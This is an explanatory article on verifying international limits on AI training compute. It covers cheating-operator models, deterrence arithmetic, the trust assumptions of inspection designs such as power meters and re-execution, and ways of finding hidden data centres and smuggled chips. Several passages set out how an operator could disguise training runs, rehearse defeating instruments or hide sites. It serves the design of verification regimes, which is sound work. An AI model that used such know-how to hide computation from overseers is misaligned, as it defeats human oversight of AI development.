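# What a cheating operator can hide from outside inspectors: adversary models in the verification of AI computing

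## What must an operator prove about its AI chips?

Verification of AI computing means checking, from outside, what a company or a state has run on its AI chips. Its main purpose is to make agreements possible between parties that do not trust each other. A state that limits its AI development while a rival secretly carries on puts itself at a disadvantage, so it will probably sign an agreement only if it can check what the rival does. The field is young, and Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, note that nobody has yet built or stress-tested many of the technologies it would need.

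Suppose two rival states sign a pact whose only rule is that neither may carry out a training run of more than 10^25 FLOP unless it declares the run and lets the other side monitor it. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and 10^25 is a one followed by 25 zeros. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than this amount of computation carries systemic risk. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, study a rule of this kind and frame the problem as the United States and China checking each other. They chose this rule partly because the size of a training run sometimes serves as a proxy for the danger of the resulting model. They also accept that later agreements may have to cover how developers refine and use a model after the main run.

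### Operators and inspectors

Each signatory is both an operator, which runs chips and must show that it complies, and an inspector, which checks the other side's claims. The operator may be a private company, but in an international agreement a government backs the company and may be helping it hide something. The inspector may be the rival state, as when the United States and the Soviet Union checked each other's nuclear forces, or a third party such as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

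Technical papers call the operator the prover and the inspector the verifier. Baker and colleagues take these terms from computer security, where they go back to a 1985 paper by Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff on interactive proofs. In an interactive proof, a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weaker verifier that a statement is true by answering questions that the verifier picks at random. In the usual example, the prover claims that two balls differ in colour, but the verifier is colour-blind and they look identical to her. She hides the balls behind her back, either swaps them or doesn't, then shows them again and asks whether she swapped them. If the colours differ, the prover can always answer correctly, but if he is lying he can only guess, and his chance of being right twenty times in a row is about one in a million.

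Inspection schemes for AI borrow much from this model. The inspector doesn't need to trust the operator or own as many chips, and catches most cheating by asking unpredictable questions. The 1985 paper also introduced zero-knowledge proofs, which convince the verifier without revealing anything except that the statement is true, and an operator with trade secrets would like something similar. The analogy fails in one important way, because an operator's statement is about machines in buildings, and no exchange of messages can establish that there isn't another building. In that paper, the prover's statement is mathematical, and the conversation itself supplies all the evidence.

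### What the chips do, and how records of it work

An AI model is a very large file of numbers called weights. Training produces the weights by repeatedly feeding the model examples, measuring its errors and adjusting the weights slightly. Inference uses the finished model to answer requests and leaves the weights unchanged. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six FLOP per weight for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text, and inference takes about two per weight for every token the model reads or writes. A model with 100 billion weights would therefore reach the pact's limit after training on about 17 trillion tokens. Training and inference both consist largely of multiplying big tables of numbers, and the same hardware does both.

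That hardware is the AI chip, a processor that carries out huge numbers of such multiplications in parallel. A cluster is a group of chips that can share a job. Baker and colleagues count chips in many locations as one cluster if a single entity controls them all, and call a cluster large-scale when it has the computing power of thousands of high-end chips. This broad definition makes sense because developers are getting better at spreading one training run over distant sites. Scher and Thiergart warn that several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could together carry out a run that none of them would attempt alone.

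Nearly every inspection scheme uses two tools from cryptography, hashes and commitments. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, often 64 characters long, that a standard formula computes from the file's contents. The same file always gives the same hash, changing one letter gives a completely different one, and for a good formula nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. A commitment uses a hash to fix data without revealing them. The operator hashes its record of a computation, usually with a random number mixed in so that nobody can test guesses about the contents, and gives the inspector the hash. If the inspector later asks for the record, she hashes what she receives and compares the two hashes. This lets her detect any change made after the commitment, but the operator may have committed to a false record in the first place.

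### From chips to FLOP

Inspectors can count chips and read clocks, whereas the pact speaks of FLOP. The conversion is simple:

chips × effective operations per second × seconds = FLOP

"Effective" is there because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022 that makes a convenient yardstick, can perform at most about 10^15 operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. Assume that it does useful work at 40 percent of that peak, a plausible rate for a well-run training job. A year has about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, so 1,000 such chips deliver

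1,000 × (4 × 10^14) × (3.15 × 10^7) ≈ 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP

in a year. They would cross the pact's limit after nine or ten months, and 4,000 of them would need about ten weeks. Nvidia's later Blackwell chips somewhat more than double the speed, which brings the time for 1,000 chips down to about four months. Cruder arithmetic, with fewer bits per number, raises the count again, so the pact would have to define which operations it counts.

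The limit therefore sits near the bottom of what Baker and colleagues call large-scale use, thousands of high-end chips over multiple months. They suggest that it may be practical to set the limit much higher, at hundreds of thousands of chips, since leading developers were already near that scale in early 2025. They also doubt that any fixed limit can work indefinitely, because chips get faster and more plentiful and algorithms need fewer operations for the same result, which makes a violation easier every year. They think verification can be used to monitor the most advanced systems and allow time to develop defences, a more modest aim than permanent prevention.

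### The four claims

What would the operator have to establish for the inspector to conclude that it has kept the rule? Baker and colleagues started from a framework that the IAEA uses for nuclear material and reworked it for computing. Operators would declare, confidentially, which large clusters they own and what they run on them. Compliance then comes down to four claims:

- **1A.** The operator has described its declared uses accurately.
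- **1B.** Those declared uses comply with the rules.
- **2A.** The declared clusters do no other large-scale work.
- **2B.** There are no undeclared large-scale clusters.

If all four claims are true, no large violation has occurred, because together they cover every case. Any large computation is either listed in the declaration or missing from it, and a missing one ran either on a cluster that the inspector knows about or on one that she doesn't.

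Suppose the inspector counts every chip, confirms that every hour appears in the records and checks that everything in the records is permitted, but takes the descriptions on trust. The operator trains a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP and records the hours as inference for a customer-service chatbot. Every check passes because nobody tested whether the descriptions were accurate, which is claim 1A. The same problem arises if the operator declares the work as non-AI computing, such as weather simulation, and Baker and colleagues count the accuracy of non-AI declarations as part of this claim.

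Without 1B, an operator can cheat without lying. It reports the run truthfully, and nobody notices that the run exceeded the limit or that no monitor came. Baker and colleagues give the examples of an openly declared deployment that lacks a required approval and honestly declared training data that contain forbidden biological sequences. Checking a run against a FLOP limit is mostly addition, although the pact would need to settle when successive runs on the same weights count as one. Rules about what a model can do are much harder to apply because tests for dangerous capabilities are still immature.

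If an inspector skips 2A, every entry on her list of jobs may be true and lawful while a third of the cluster's working hours are missing from it. If she skips 2B, the declared sites may be in order while the forbidden run takes place at a site she has never heard of. Baker and colleagues point out that the undeclared cluster could also be an unlisted group of machines inside a data centre she already knows about.

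An operator that wants to cheat needs only one of these openings, and a sensible one will choose the claim on which it is least likely to be caught. If inspectors would detect a false statement about three of the claims 95 times in 100 and about the fourth 30 times in 100, the regime detects cheating about 30 times in 100. Improving the stronger checks does not raise that rate. This reasoning assumes an operator that weighs its chances, close to what cryptographers call a covert adversary. Baker and colleagues note two gaps in the reasoning. The easiest violation to hide may also be the most expensive to carry out, and small violations can add up. For example, 6 × 10^24 FLOP of unlisted work on declared machines and the same amount on hidden ones total 1.2 × 10^25, which is over the limit, though neither part exceeds it alone. They propose a safety margin, such as setting the threshold for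 each check at half the limit in the pact.

Even a regime without weak points would not make the inspector completely confident. Baker and colleagues mention 90 percent confidence as a level an inspector might accept, and they propose six largely independent layers of checks to increase the inspector's confidence.

### Why it is hard to prove that nothing happened

An operator can show that it trained a particular model by giving the inspector the data, the code and copies of the weights saved during training. The inspector can then rerun some of the steps and compare the results with the saved weights. To show that it trained no other large model, the operator must account for everything its chips did over the whole period and show that it had no other chips. Examining its public products is not enough, because the operator could keep a secret model out of them.

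In practice, an operator can show that its chips did no forbidden work by accounting for what they did instead. Scher and Thiergart describe how a data centre could keep a registry of what its chips do, let the inspector confirm that the entries are correct, and then argue that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a violation. They call this argument non-trivial, and it requires more exact accounts as the operator grows. An operator with 100,000 chips of the H100's speed can perform about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP in a year. The pact's limit is 0.8 percent of that, so an inspector who has explained 99 percent of the chip-hours still cannot exclude a forbidden run in the remaining one percent. With a million chips, the limit is only 0.08 percent of the yearly total.

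Nuclear inspectors have a similar but easier task, because enrichment changes uranium in a way they can measure. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent of the isotope uranium-235, fuel for most power reactors 3 to 5 percent, and weapons material around 90 percent, so a laboratory can tell from a sample how far the uranium has been enriched. A chip that has trained a forbidden model is physically the same as one that has spent the year answering students' questions, and its working memory empties when the power goes off. Centrifuges are perhaps a fairer comparison, since they can also serve a permitted or a forbidden purpose, but they tend to leave traces of uranium in the plant that inspectors can swab for.

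Baker and colleagues considered tracking electricity, data or algorithms instead of chips, but electricity has far too many other uses, and data and algorithms take up very little space. Chips are easier to count, but they look the same in permitted and forbidden use, so counting them only establishes how much an operator could have computed. Inspectors have to learn what it did compute from measurements taken during the work or from records, and the operator produces most of the records.

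### Where diplomacy stands at the end of 2026

No pact like the one in the example exists, and no publicly known agreement in force between the United States and China caps training runs or obliges either country to let the other check its chips. After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September 2026, their governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The official statements quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) promise an exchange of views and set no limits. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to share methods for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 gave 27 November as the date of the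 next round in *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and, by Bessent's account, agreed that humans must take part in major military decisions that involve AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that this understanding appears in no written statement from the talks, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. In December, Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, relaying the South China Morning Post, described the status of the dialogue and the incident channel as unclear.

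## How capable is the cheating operator assumed to be?

One kind of cheating operator weighs its chances and lies about whichever of the four claims is safest to lie about. Another might report everything truthfully and only snoop, and another might not care who notices. A check that works well against one kind can be useless against the others, so designers have to decide which kind they are guarding against.

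### Curious, malicious and covert operators

Cryptographers draw these distinctions in the study of secure multiparty computation, where parties who distrust each other compute a joint result from private data. Two companies might want to learn which made the higher bid without revealing the bids. A semi-honest party follows every instruction but studies the messages it receives for extra information. A malicious party may depart from the instructions in any way. Aumann and Lindell (2010), in *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, added the covert adversary, which may also depart from the instructions in any way but does not want to be caught. They had in mind business, politics and diplomacy, where honesty can't be assumed but exposure brings embarrassment and bad press.

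A semi-honest operator of AI chips would declare all its jobs correctly, so the inspector would have no violation to find. At most, it would study her questions to learn what her government worries about. The semi-honest model fits the inspector better, since she may do her job properly and still remember trade secrets she sees. A malicious operator could lock the gates or cut the cables to her instruments. A covert operator can't do either if the pact treats a refusal to cooperate as a sign of violation, an approach that Baker and colleagues borrow from nuclear non-proliferation. It has to leave the instruments running, answer every request and make the answers look right.

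Aumann and Lindell introduced the covert adversary because very few protocols that could withstand a malicious party were efficient enough to use. They aimed instead for a good chance of catching a cheat. In their protocol, one party prepares several scrambled copies of the calculation, and the other opens all but one, chosen at random, to check them. The chance of detection is one half with three copies and about nine tenths with ten, provided that a second security setting rises with the number of copies. A cheat who passes this check can read the other party's data or bias the result. An inspector who reruns a random sample of an operator's jobs makes a similar trade-off, since she repeats only a small part of the computing and accepts that some cheating may get through.

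The deterrence factor, written ε, sets the guaranteed chance of detection. Under Aumann and Lindell's final definition, if a strategy has probability p of succeeding as a cheat, the honest parties catch it with probability at least ε × p. With ε = 0.5 and p = 0.2, they catch it at least one time in ten. The definition includes p because a party may cheat only rarely. The conference version of their paper considers a party that behaves honestly 99 times in 100, which no protocol can catch half the time. The guarantee holds against every adversary the definition covers, including one with no fear of exposure, but whether detection deters an adversary depends on what it wants.

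### How large a penalty deters a cheat?

Deterrence also needs a penalty, and Aumann and Lindell do not model one. *Perfectly Secure Message Transmission against Rational Adversaries* (2020) makes this point about their work, which deals with detecting a cheat and leaves open what happens next. Once a pact supplies the penalty, a simple rule follows. Inspection deters a violation when

chance of detection × cost of exposure > gain from cheating

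Aumann and Lindell expect a covert adversary to weigh the risk of exposure against the benefits of cheating, though they do not state the rule in this form. The rule assumes that the operator cares only about the average outcome. It also depends on how likely the operator thinks exposure is, which may differ from the real chance.

Suppose inspectors have a 5 percent chance each month of detecting a hidden training run, independent of other months. Their chance of detecting it within a year is then 1 − 0.95^12, or about 46 percent. If the finished model is worth 10 billion dollars to the operator, exposure has to cost the operator more than 10 / 0.46, or about 22 billion dollars, to deter cheating. With only one monthly check, the figure would be 200 billion.

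Monthly checks are independent if passing one doesn't change the operator's chance of passing the next. Often they aren't independent. Suppose the operator's hiding method either always evades the instruments or never does, and there is a 95 percent chance that it always does. The eleven later checks then add nothing, and the chance of detection stays at 5 percent all year. In a milder case, half of the available methods always work and the other half carry a 10 percent risk of detection each month. The risk in the first month is still 5 percent on average, but the chance of detection over a year is 36 percent, and it never passes 50 percent however long the checks continue. Dependence can also help the inspector. If she visits a different twentieth of the sites each month and always recognises a violation when she sees one, and the operator can't move the hidden work, she has a 60 percent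 chance of finding it within a year.

| How the monthly checks behave | Chance of detection in a year | Penalty needed to deter a gain of $10 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Independent of each other | 46% | over $22 billion |
| Half of all hiding methods always work | 36% | over $28 billion |
| Same outcome every month | 5% | over $200 billion |
| A different 5% of sites each month | 60% | over $17 billion |

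A year may also be the wrong period over which to count checks. At the speeds given earlier, 4,000 H100 chips reach the example pact's limit in about ten weeks, which allows only two monthly checks. Even if these are independent, the chance of detection is just under 10 percent and the penalty has to exceed 100 billion dollars. An operator with more chips faces even fewer checks, unless the inspector can also examine what the chips did between visits.

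These figures assume that the operator keeps the model after exposure. Aumann and Lindell give three versions of their definition, and in the strictest a cheat learns nothing if the protocol detects it. They compare letting a detected cheat keep what it learned to letting a captured bank robber keep the money. If a pact could make the operator give up the model, the operator would gain only when it escaped detection, and the penalty in the independent case would fall from 22 billion dollars to about 12 billion. But a model's weights are a file, so inspectors would struggle to establish that no copy had survived.

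Exposure also does a cheating operator little harm if other governments don't believe the accusation. *Payment Schemes from Limited Information with Applications in Distributed Computing* (2021) notes that ordinary covert security gives the parties no way to convince an outsider of who cheated. Some later protocols add public verifiability, which *Verifiable Privacy-Preserving Computing* (2023) describes as letting the honest parties produce a certificate that proves who cheated without disclosing their own private data. Inspectors under an AI pact could have nearly as strong proof if an operator signed a commitment and later handed over a record that didn't match it. An odd power reading would persuade fewer people, since faulty equipment can produce one too.

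### When would a state accept exposure?

Aumann and Lindell warn that a covert adversary will not always put avoiding exposure first. A state might believe that its forbidden model would give it such an advantage that rivals could no longer punish it. If it puts the chance of this at one half, the expected penalty halves, and the penalty needed to deter it in the example rises from 22 billion dollars to about 44 billion. If it is certain of gaining that advantage, no threatened penalty will deter it. The timing of an alarm matters for the same reason, since detection in the ninth month of a ten-month run leaves the other side one month to investigate, decide and act.

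The state may also doubt that it will be punished. Baker and colleagues list several possible penalties: sanctions, export controls, the withdrawal of security guarantees or of shared AI benefits, and cyber or military attack. They note that such measures hurt both sides and would ideally deter cheating without anyone carrying them out. A government has less to fear if it thinks its rival will hold back to avoid harming itself. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of violating the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned a class of land-based missiles, and Russia denied it. Five years later the United States withdrew, and the ban lapsed for both countries.

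A state can also leave a pact. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a member withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. North Korea announced its withdrawal in January 2003 and tested a nuclear device in October 2006. An AI pact could give much less warning. An operator could spend years buying chips and doing only permitted work, properly declaring all of it, and then withdraw. With 100,000 chips as fast as the H100, it would pass the example pact's limit in about three days.

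If a state is prepared to leave the agreement or be caught cheating, inspection serves as a warning system. It can still reveal a hidden run, because the chance of detection does not depend on whether the operator fears being caught, but the warning's value depends on how much time it leaves to respond. To provide this warning, an inspector would want to know how many chips the state owns, even if all of them are doing permitted work.

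### How much do designers assume a state can do?

Baker and colleagues judged each verification method partly by its chance of quickly detecting a violation by "a highly motivated major government". They assumed that such a government could have chip designers, chip manufacturers, cloud companies and users all working together against the inspector. The inspector therefore can't use the usual shortcuts in computer security, such as trusting the chips' built-in performance counters instead of using external sensors to estimate how much work the chips have done. Several of the security experts whom Baker and colleagues interviewed said the scenario differed from the threats they normally study. The team also designed its detailed technical tests as software with fixed rules, in case no human or AI auditors were available to probe further.

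*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) makes four pessimistic assumptions, which describe the difficulty of the inspector's task more than the cheat's resources. The first is that developers can spread training over many data centres with little loss of efficiency, so inspectors have to cover small sites as well as large ones. The second is that rapid progress in algorithms may let a given amount of computing produce far more capable systems. The third is that armed forces and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and the fourth is that future treaties may have to cover even that work in detail. The last two rule out the easy solution of having the operator open its files.

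They chose these four assumptions so that their conclusions would hold even if technology and politics changed. A scheme that works under all four should also work when conditions are easier. On this basis, they conclude that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after about five years of serious effort.

A method that fails against a major government may still be adequate against a company acting alone, or against a state that has to buy all its chips from abroad. Designers who plan only for the strongest opponent may reject cheap checks that would have worked on most operators. For a pact between the United States and China, assuming the strongest opponent seems right to methodically cautious planners, since each country has a large intelligence service and its own chip industry.

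### Practising on a copy

A state can buy or build the instruments that the inspector uses, set up a replica of a monitored data centre and practise cheating on it in secret. Failed attempts carry no penalty because the inspector never learns of them. Open designs, a common remedy for distrust, make this practice easier because they show the operator exactly what to copy. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides use simple instruments of the same open design, so that each can examine them for hidden functions. They recognise that openness can help an operator find ways to fool the checks, and suggest that it may be best to publish some details and keep others confidential.

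At the real site, the operator has to succeed every time, because one failure is enough for the inspector to detect the cheating. Suppose hiding a training run requires the operator to defeat an instrument once a day for a year. A method that works in 99 of 100 rehearsals has less than a 3 percent chance of lasting the year. For a 90 percent chance, it can fail no more than about once in 3,500 attempts. To be 95 percent confident that the method is that reliable, the operator would need roughly 10,000 rehearsals without a failure. If the method has to defeat several instruments at once, it must be this reliable against all of them together.

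The defender's advantage is smaller when failures aren't random. A flaw in an instrument may let the same trick work every day, and rehearsal is a good way to find such flaws. Once an operator has found one, later checks add nothing to the first, as in the third row of the table above. The inspector's best response is to use things that the operator can't put in its replica. She can choose at random which jobs to examine, keep some of her tests secret, or re-examine old records with better software. If the operator committed to those records at the time, they must also withstand tools written later.

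### What each design takes on trust

Any inspector has to trust something, and *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) is unusually explicit about what. In the paper, the operator controls the machine's workload, number formats, clock speeds and idle states. The inspector trusts her power meter completely and assumes that the declared work really ran. Other designs require trust in different things. In one, which Baker and colleagues trace partly to a 2023 paper by Yonadav Shavit, the inspector reruns random segments of the declared work on computers she trusts. If she instead uses network taps, which read the data passing between machines, she has to trust the taps and be able to read the traffic. Harack and colleagues propose special-purpose monitoring hardware together with a data centre that both sides have verified.

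| Design | What the operator controls | What the inspector trusts | What is out of scope | What fails if the trust is misplaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-execution, in Shavit's 2023 proposal and Baker and colleagues | Its chips, code, data and records | The computers that rerun the work, and tests for faked records | Work missing from the records | False records pass as true |
| Security features inside chips, Baker and colleagues | The building, the network and the jobs | The chip's design, its manufacture and its secret signing key | Chips without these features | Chips sign false reports |
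| Network taps, Baker and colleagues | The machines and what they send | The taps, and access to unencrypted data or the keys | Traffic on links without a tap | Undeclared work passes as declared work |
| Tracking of chips from the factory, Baker and colleagues | The chips after purchase | Factory counts, chip identities and random inspections | What the chips compute | Missing chips appear to be in place |
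| Whistleblower programmes, Baker and colleagues | The choice and surveillance of staff | That some of those who know will speak | Small violations that need few people | Silence looks like compliance |
| Monitoring hardware and a shared data centre, Harack and colleagues | Its own data centres and their workloads | The monitoring hardware and the shared site | Mobile devices such as AI-enabled weapons | Wrong verdicts, or leaked secrets |
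| Power meter, Kimpson and colleagues | Workload, number formats, clocks and idle states | The meter, and that the declared work ran | Proof that the declared work ran, and the type of work | The limit on hidden work no longer holds |

A result about what an operator can hide therefore holds only under its trust assumptions. Kimpson and colleagues find that the hidden work their power meter cannot rule out ranges from 116 percent of the machine's declared capacity down to about 6 percent, depending on what else the inspector can observe or rerun. They also point out that several rival methods rely on equipment the operator controls. Readings from a chip's own counters, for instance, would need tamper-resistant connections and trustworthy monitoring software that do not yet exist.

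Combining designs helps only if they do not all depend on the same thing. Re-execution can check that the declared work really ran, which the power meter cannot. But if the operator has compromised the computers that do the rerunning, the inspector loses both the re-execution result and the limit she calculated from the meter. Most of the designs in the table also apply only to machines she already knows about. The exceptions are tracking chips and encouraging whistleblowers, either of which could lead her to a data centre the operator never declared.

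## Can chips or data centres be kept off the declaration?

Claim 2B, that there are no undeclared large clusters, needs its own evidence, because an inspector learns nothing about an unlisted site by checking the listed ones. A hidden site with 10,000 chips as fast as the H100 would exceed the example pact's limit in about four weeks, however good the checks were elsewhere.

Many verification designs exclude hidden sites, because finding an unknown building is a job for satellites, customs officers and spies. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) sorted the measures in eight proposals for AI agreements. They found more attention to controlling chips that are already monitored than to finding hidden chips or keeping new ones from escaping monitoring.

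### Iraq before 1991

Nuclear inspectors once made the same omission. Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and through the 1980s IAEA inspectors regularly visited its research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and found the declared nuclear material in order. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors far wider rights of access, and within months they uncovered a large uranium enrichment programme that Iraq had never declared. Some of the work had been done at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings the earlier inspectors had no right to enter. A much bigger plant stood at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, and an Iraqi defector's account had helped point inspectors to it.

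The IAEA's board then reaffirmed, in 1992, that inspectors could ask to visit undeclared locations. The Additional Protocol of 1997 is voluntary, but states that accept it must declare much more, including research and the manufacture of centrifuge parts. They must also let inspectors visit a wider range of places, usually at 24 hours' notice, and take swabs there. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) notes that the agency now routinely compares states' declarations with satellite pictures. An AI inspectorate could copy most of this, but not the swabs, because computing leaves no residue.

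### Which methods could find a hidden site?

Wasil and colleagues sort ten verification methods by the cooperation they need. National technical means need little or none from the suspected state. Access-dependent methods need its permission, and hardware-dependent methods need an agreement on how manufacturers build chips. The table covers the methods relevant to undeclared sites. It gives sizes in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would match the computing power of a given mix of chips.

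| Method | What it observes | What it needs from the inspected state | What it could plausibly miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| **National technical means** | | | |
| Satellite and thermal imagery | Cooling plant, power lines, building work | Nothing | Sites below about 10,000; larger ones if concealed |
| Electricity monitoring | Large loads that run day and night | Utility records, unless spies obtain them | Sites of about 1,000 or fewer; larger ones with their own power |
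| Customs and financial records | Chips and payments crossing borders | Little, if its trading partners help | A site of any size with home-made chips |
| Whistleblowers | What insiders know | No formal consent | Sites with few and loyal staff |
| **Access-dependent methods** | | | |
| Interviews | What staff say when questioned | Access to its staff | Sites whose staff are not on the interview list |
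| Challenge inspections | The inside of a suspected building | Entry at short notice | A site of any size that nobody suspects |
| Factory counts | Every new chip and its destination | Access to its factories and data centres | A site of any size with chips made before the count began |
| **Hardware-dependent methods** | | | |
| Remote location checks | The rough position of a chip | Chips with the feature, left switched on and connected | A site of any size with older or silent chips |

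### Heat, cooling and electricity

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably detect data centres only above about 10 megawatts, the power draw of roughly 10,000 H100s. A data centre of that size needs cooling towers or large chillers, which look out of place on a building of only 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same air-cooled units as a hospital or a supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container.

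The 10-megawatt figure rests on a single test, in which Joshua Clymer's image classifier recognised every data centre in its sample above that size and missed all four below it. Koopmanschap and Barten accept that more effort, or an intelligence agency's own methods, might find smaller sites. But this detection threshold is measured in power, and newer chips do more work per megawatt. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Google Omaha* that the Nebraska site holds 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 megawatts and will hold 904,000 on 395 megawatts in 2028. At that later ratio, a 10-megawatt site would hold about 23,000 H100-equivalents and could pass the pact's limit in under two weeks.

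These estimates also assume that nobody is hiding the building. If somebody is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out undetected sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. Wasil and colleagues expected infrared cameras to help, because so much heat is difficult to mask. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026), Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser examined the extreme case of a site of 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed. They concluded that thermal satellites would probably not detect it once it was running.

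Building and maintaining a seabed site would be much harder to hide. Teague and colleagues estimate that only 20 to 30 ships worldwide can lay the power cables it would need, and that few shipyards could make the hulls. It would also need constant repairs. Meta's 54-day training run on 16,384 H100s had 419 unexpected interruptions, about one every three hours. Teague and colleagues consider the seabed an unlikely choice because a cheat would find it easier to put the chips underground or in an ordinary-looking industrial building. Inspectors should probably worry more about those two options, which nobody has yet studied in the same detail.

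Underground construction leaves signs on the surface. In 2021, analysts estimated that Iran was 18 to 24 months from finishing a centrifuge assembly hall inside a mountain at Natanz, partly by tracking construction workers in satellite data (Defense One, 2021). But they knew where to look because Natanz was a known nuclear site.

Electricity use narrows the search in a similar way, because a data centre draws nearly constant power day and night and few other businesses do. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, few enough for an inspectorate to check one by one. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) relies partly on transmission lines for such large loads being visible from space. Inspectors might then visit every aluminium smelter, for instance, to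 make sure that none had become a data centre. That would work for big industrial sites, which are few and well known, but not for a thousand small business parks. A load of 100 kilowatts, enough for 100 H100s, does not stand out among millions of commercial customers.

### Following the chips and the money

Between 2022 and 2025 the United States barred exports of its best AI chips to China, but smugglers sent large numbers there. The smuggling is the nearest thing to a real test of how many chips people can hide from a government that is looking for them, although American officials had no right to search Chinese data centres. In the largest case, made public in March 2026, US prosecutors accused people at the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers.

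Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) counts nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents in public allegations through the end of 2025. Allowing for unnoticed cases, its median estimate is 660,000, with a 90 percent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. That median is about a third of China's AI computing power. The newsletter ChinaTalk had earlier estimated 452,000 for the same period, with a range from 194,000 to 1.3 million. For 2024 alone, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated 140,000 chips, with a range from 20,000 to 800,000.

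The agreement between these figures supports them less than it seems to, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS number and Epoch AI took part of its model from the same work. CNAS (2025) relied in part on 132 listings from three Chinese online marketplaces and called these data patchy and likely unreliable. Epoch AI also had to assume what share of smuggling is detected. It chose about a quarter, with a wide range, and this choice was influenced by detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

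Customs records can expose such trade even when nobody reports it. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded 3.8 billion dollars of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only 0.6 billion dollars of server exports to China. C4ADS (2026), a research organisation that works from trade and company records, traced 50 shipments worth about 13.4 million dollars through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. Payments can also provide leads, and Wasil and colleagues suggest having banks report unusually large purchases of AI hardware. But both trade analyses appeared in September 2026, many months after most of the shipments. If an inspector learned of a hidden stock that late, the training run would probably already be finished.

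### People who know

A large hidden site needs builders, electricians, technicians and researchers, and any of them might talk. The US securities regulator pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties resulting from their information. Wasil and colleagues cite a case in which three people shared 83 million dollars after revealing that the bank Merrill Lynch had misused customers' money.

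An engineer who reports a secret government project risks far more than a bank employee does, and her government may stop her from reaching the inspectorate. Wasil and colleagues therefore suggest regular interviews in person, so that talking to an inspector draws no suspicion. Baker and colleagues count whistleblowing, interviews and national intelligence as three separate layers of verification, and treat satellite images only as a supplement. They say it is unclear how effective any of the three layers would be. Whistleblowing depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they remain, so a site with a few dozen vetted staff might stay secret for years.

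### Surprise visits and factory counts

A suspicion is enough for a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a site the state has not declared. Once inside, inspectors would easily recognise server racks and their cooling equipment. The Chemical Weapons Convention has allowed such visits since 1997, but no member requested one in its first 25 years. Governments may hesitate to make an accusation that could prove wrong or provoke one in return. An AI treaty could make visits seem less accusatory by giving each side a yearly quota, as New START did with its 18 annual inspections of declared nuclear forces.

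Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for data centres, partly because developers can increasingly spread one training run over many small sites. Very few companies make the necessary parts. Koopmanschap and Barten note that Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, that three firms make the fast memory they need, and that one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors at a few plants could record each chip's identity and track it until a declared data centre installed it. Most of those plants are outside the United States and China, so the count would depend less on cooperation from those two rivals than from Taiwan and South Korea.

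A registry can only follow chips made after it opens, and by Epoch AI's count about 20 million H100-equivalents already exist. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to the company that owns them. They expect that investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for, and take this as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. Investigators who know who owns a chip may still not know where it is. Epoch AI has catalogued the buildings that hold only 15 percent of the total, though it looked only for the largest. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that many sites below 100 megawatts could add up to significant computing power.

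The chip count is also uncertain. In April 2026 Epoch AI corrected a bookkeeping error that had inflated both the world total and the category for unidentified owners by about a million H100-equivalents. That is as much as Koopmanschap and Barten expect to remain untraced. Each quarter without a registry adds to the problem, since the computing power sold per quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom alone shipped chips equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026.

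Declaring nearly all computing would not be enough to prevent cheating. The scenario *AI 2040* proposes an agreement called Plan A that aims to cover about 99 percent of the world's AI computing. If the total were 20 million H100-equivalents, the remaining one percent would be 200,000, which could pass the example pact's limit in a day and a half. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman also objects that the parties would still have to trust each other's first declarations.

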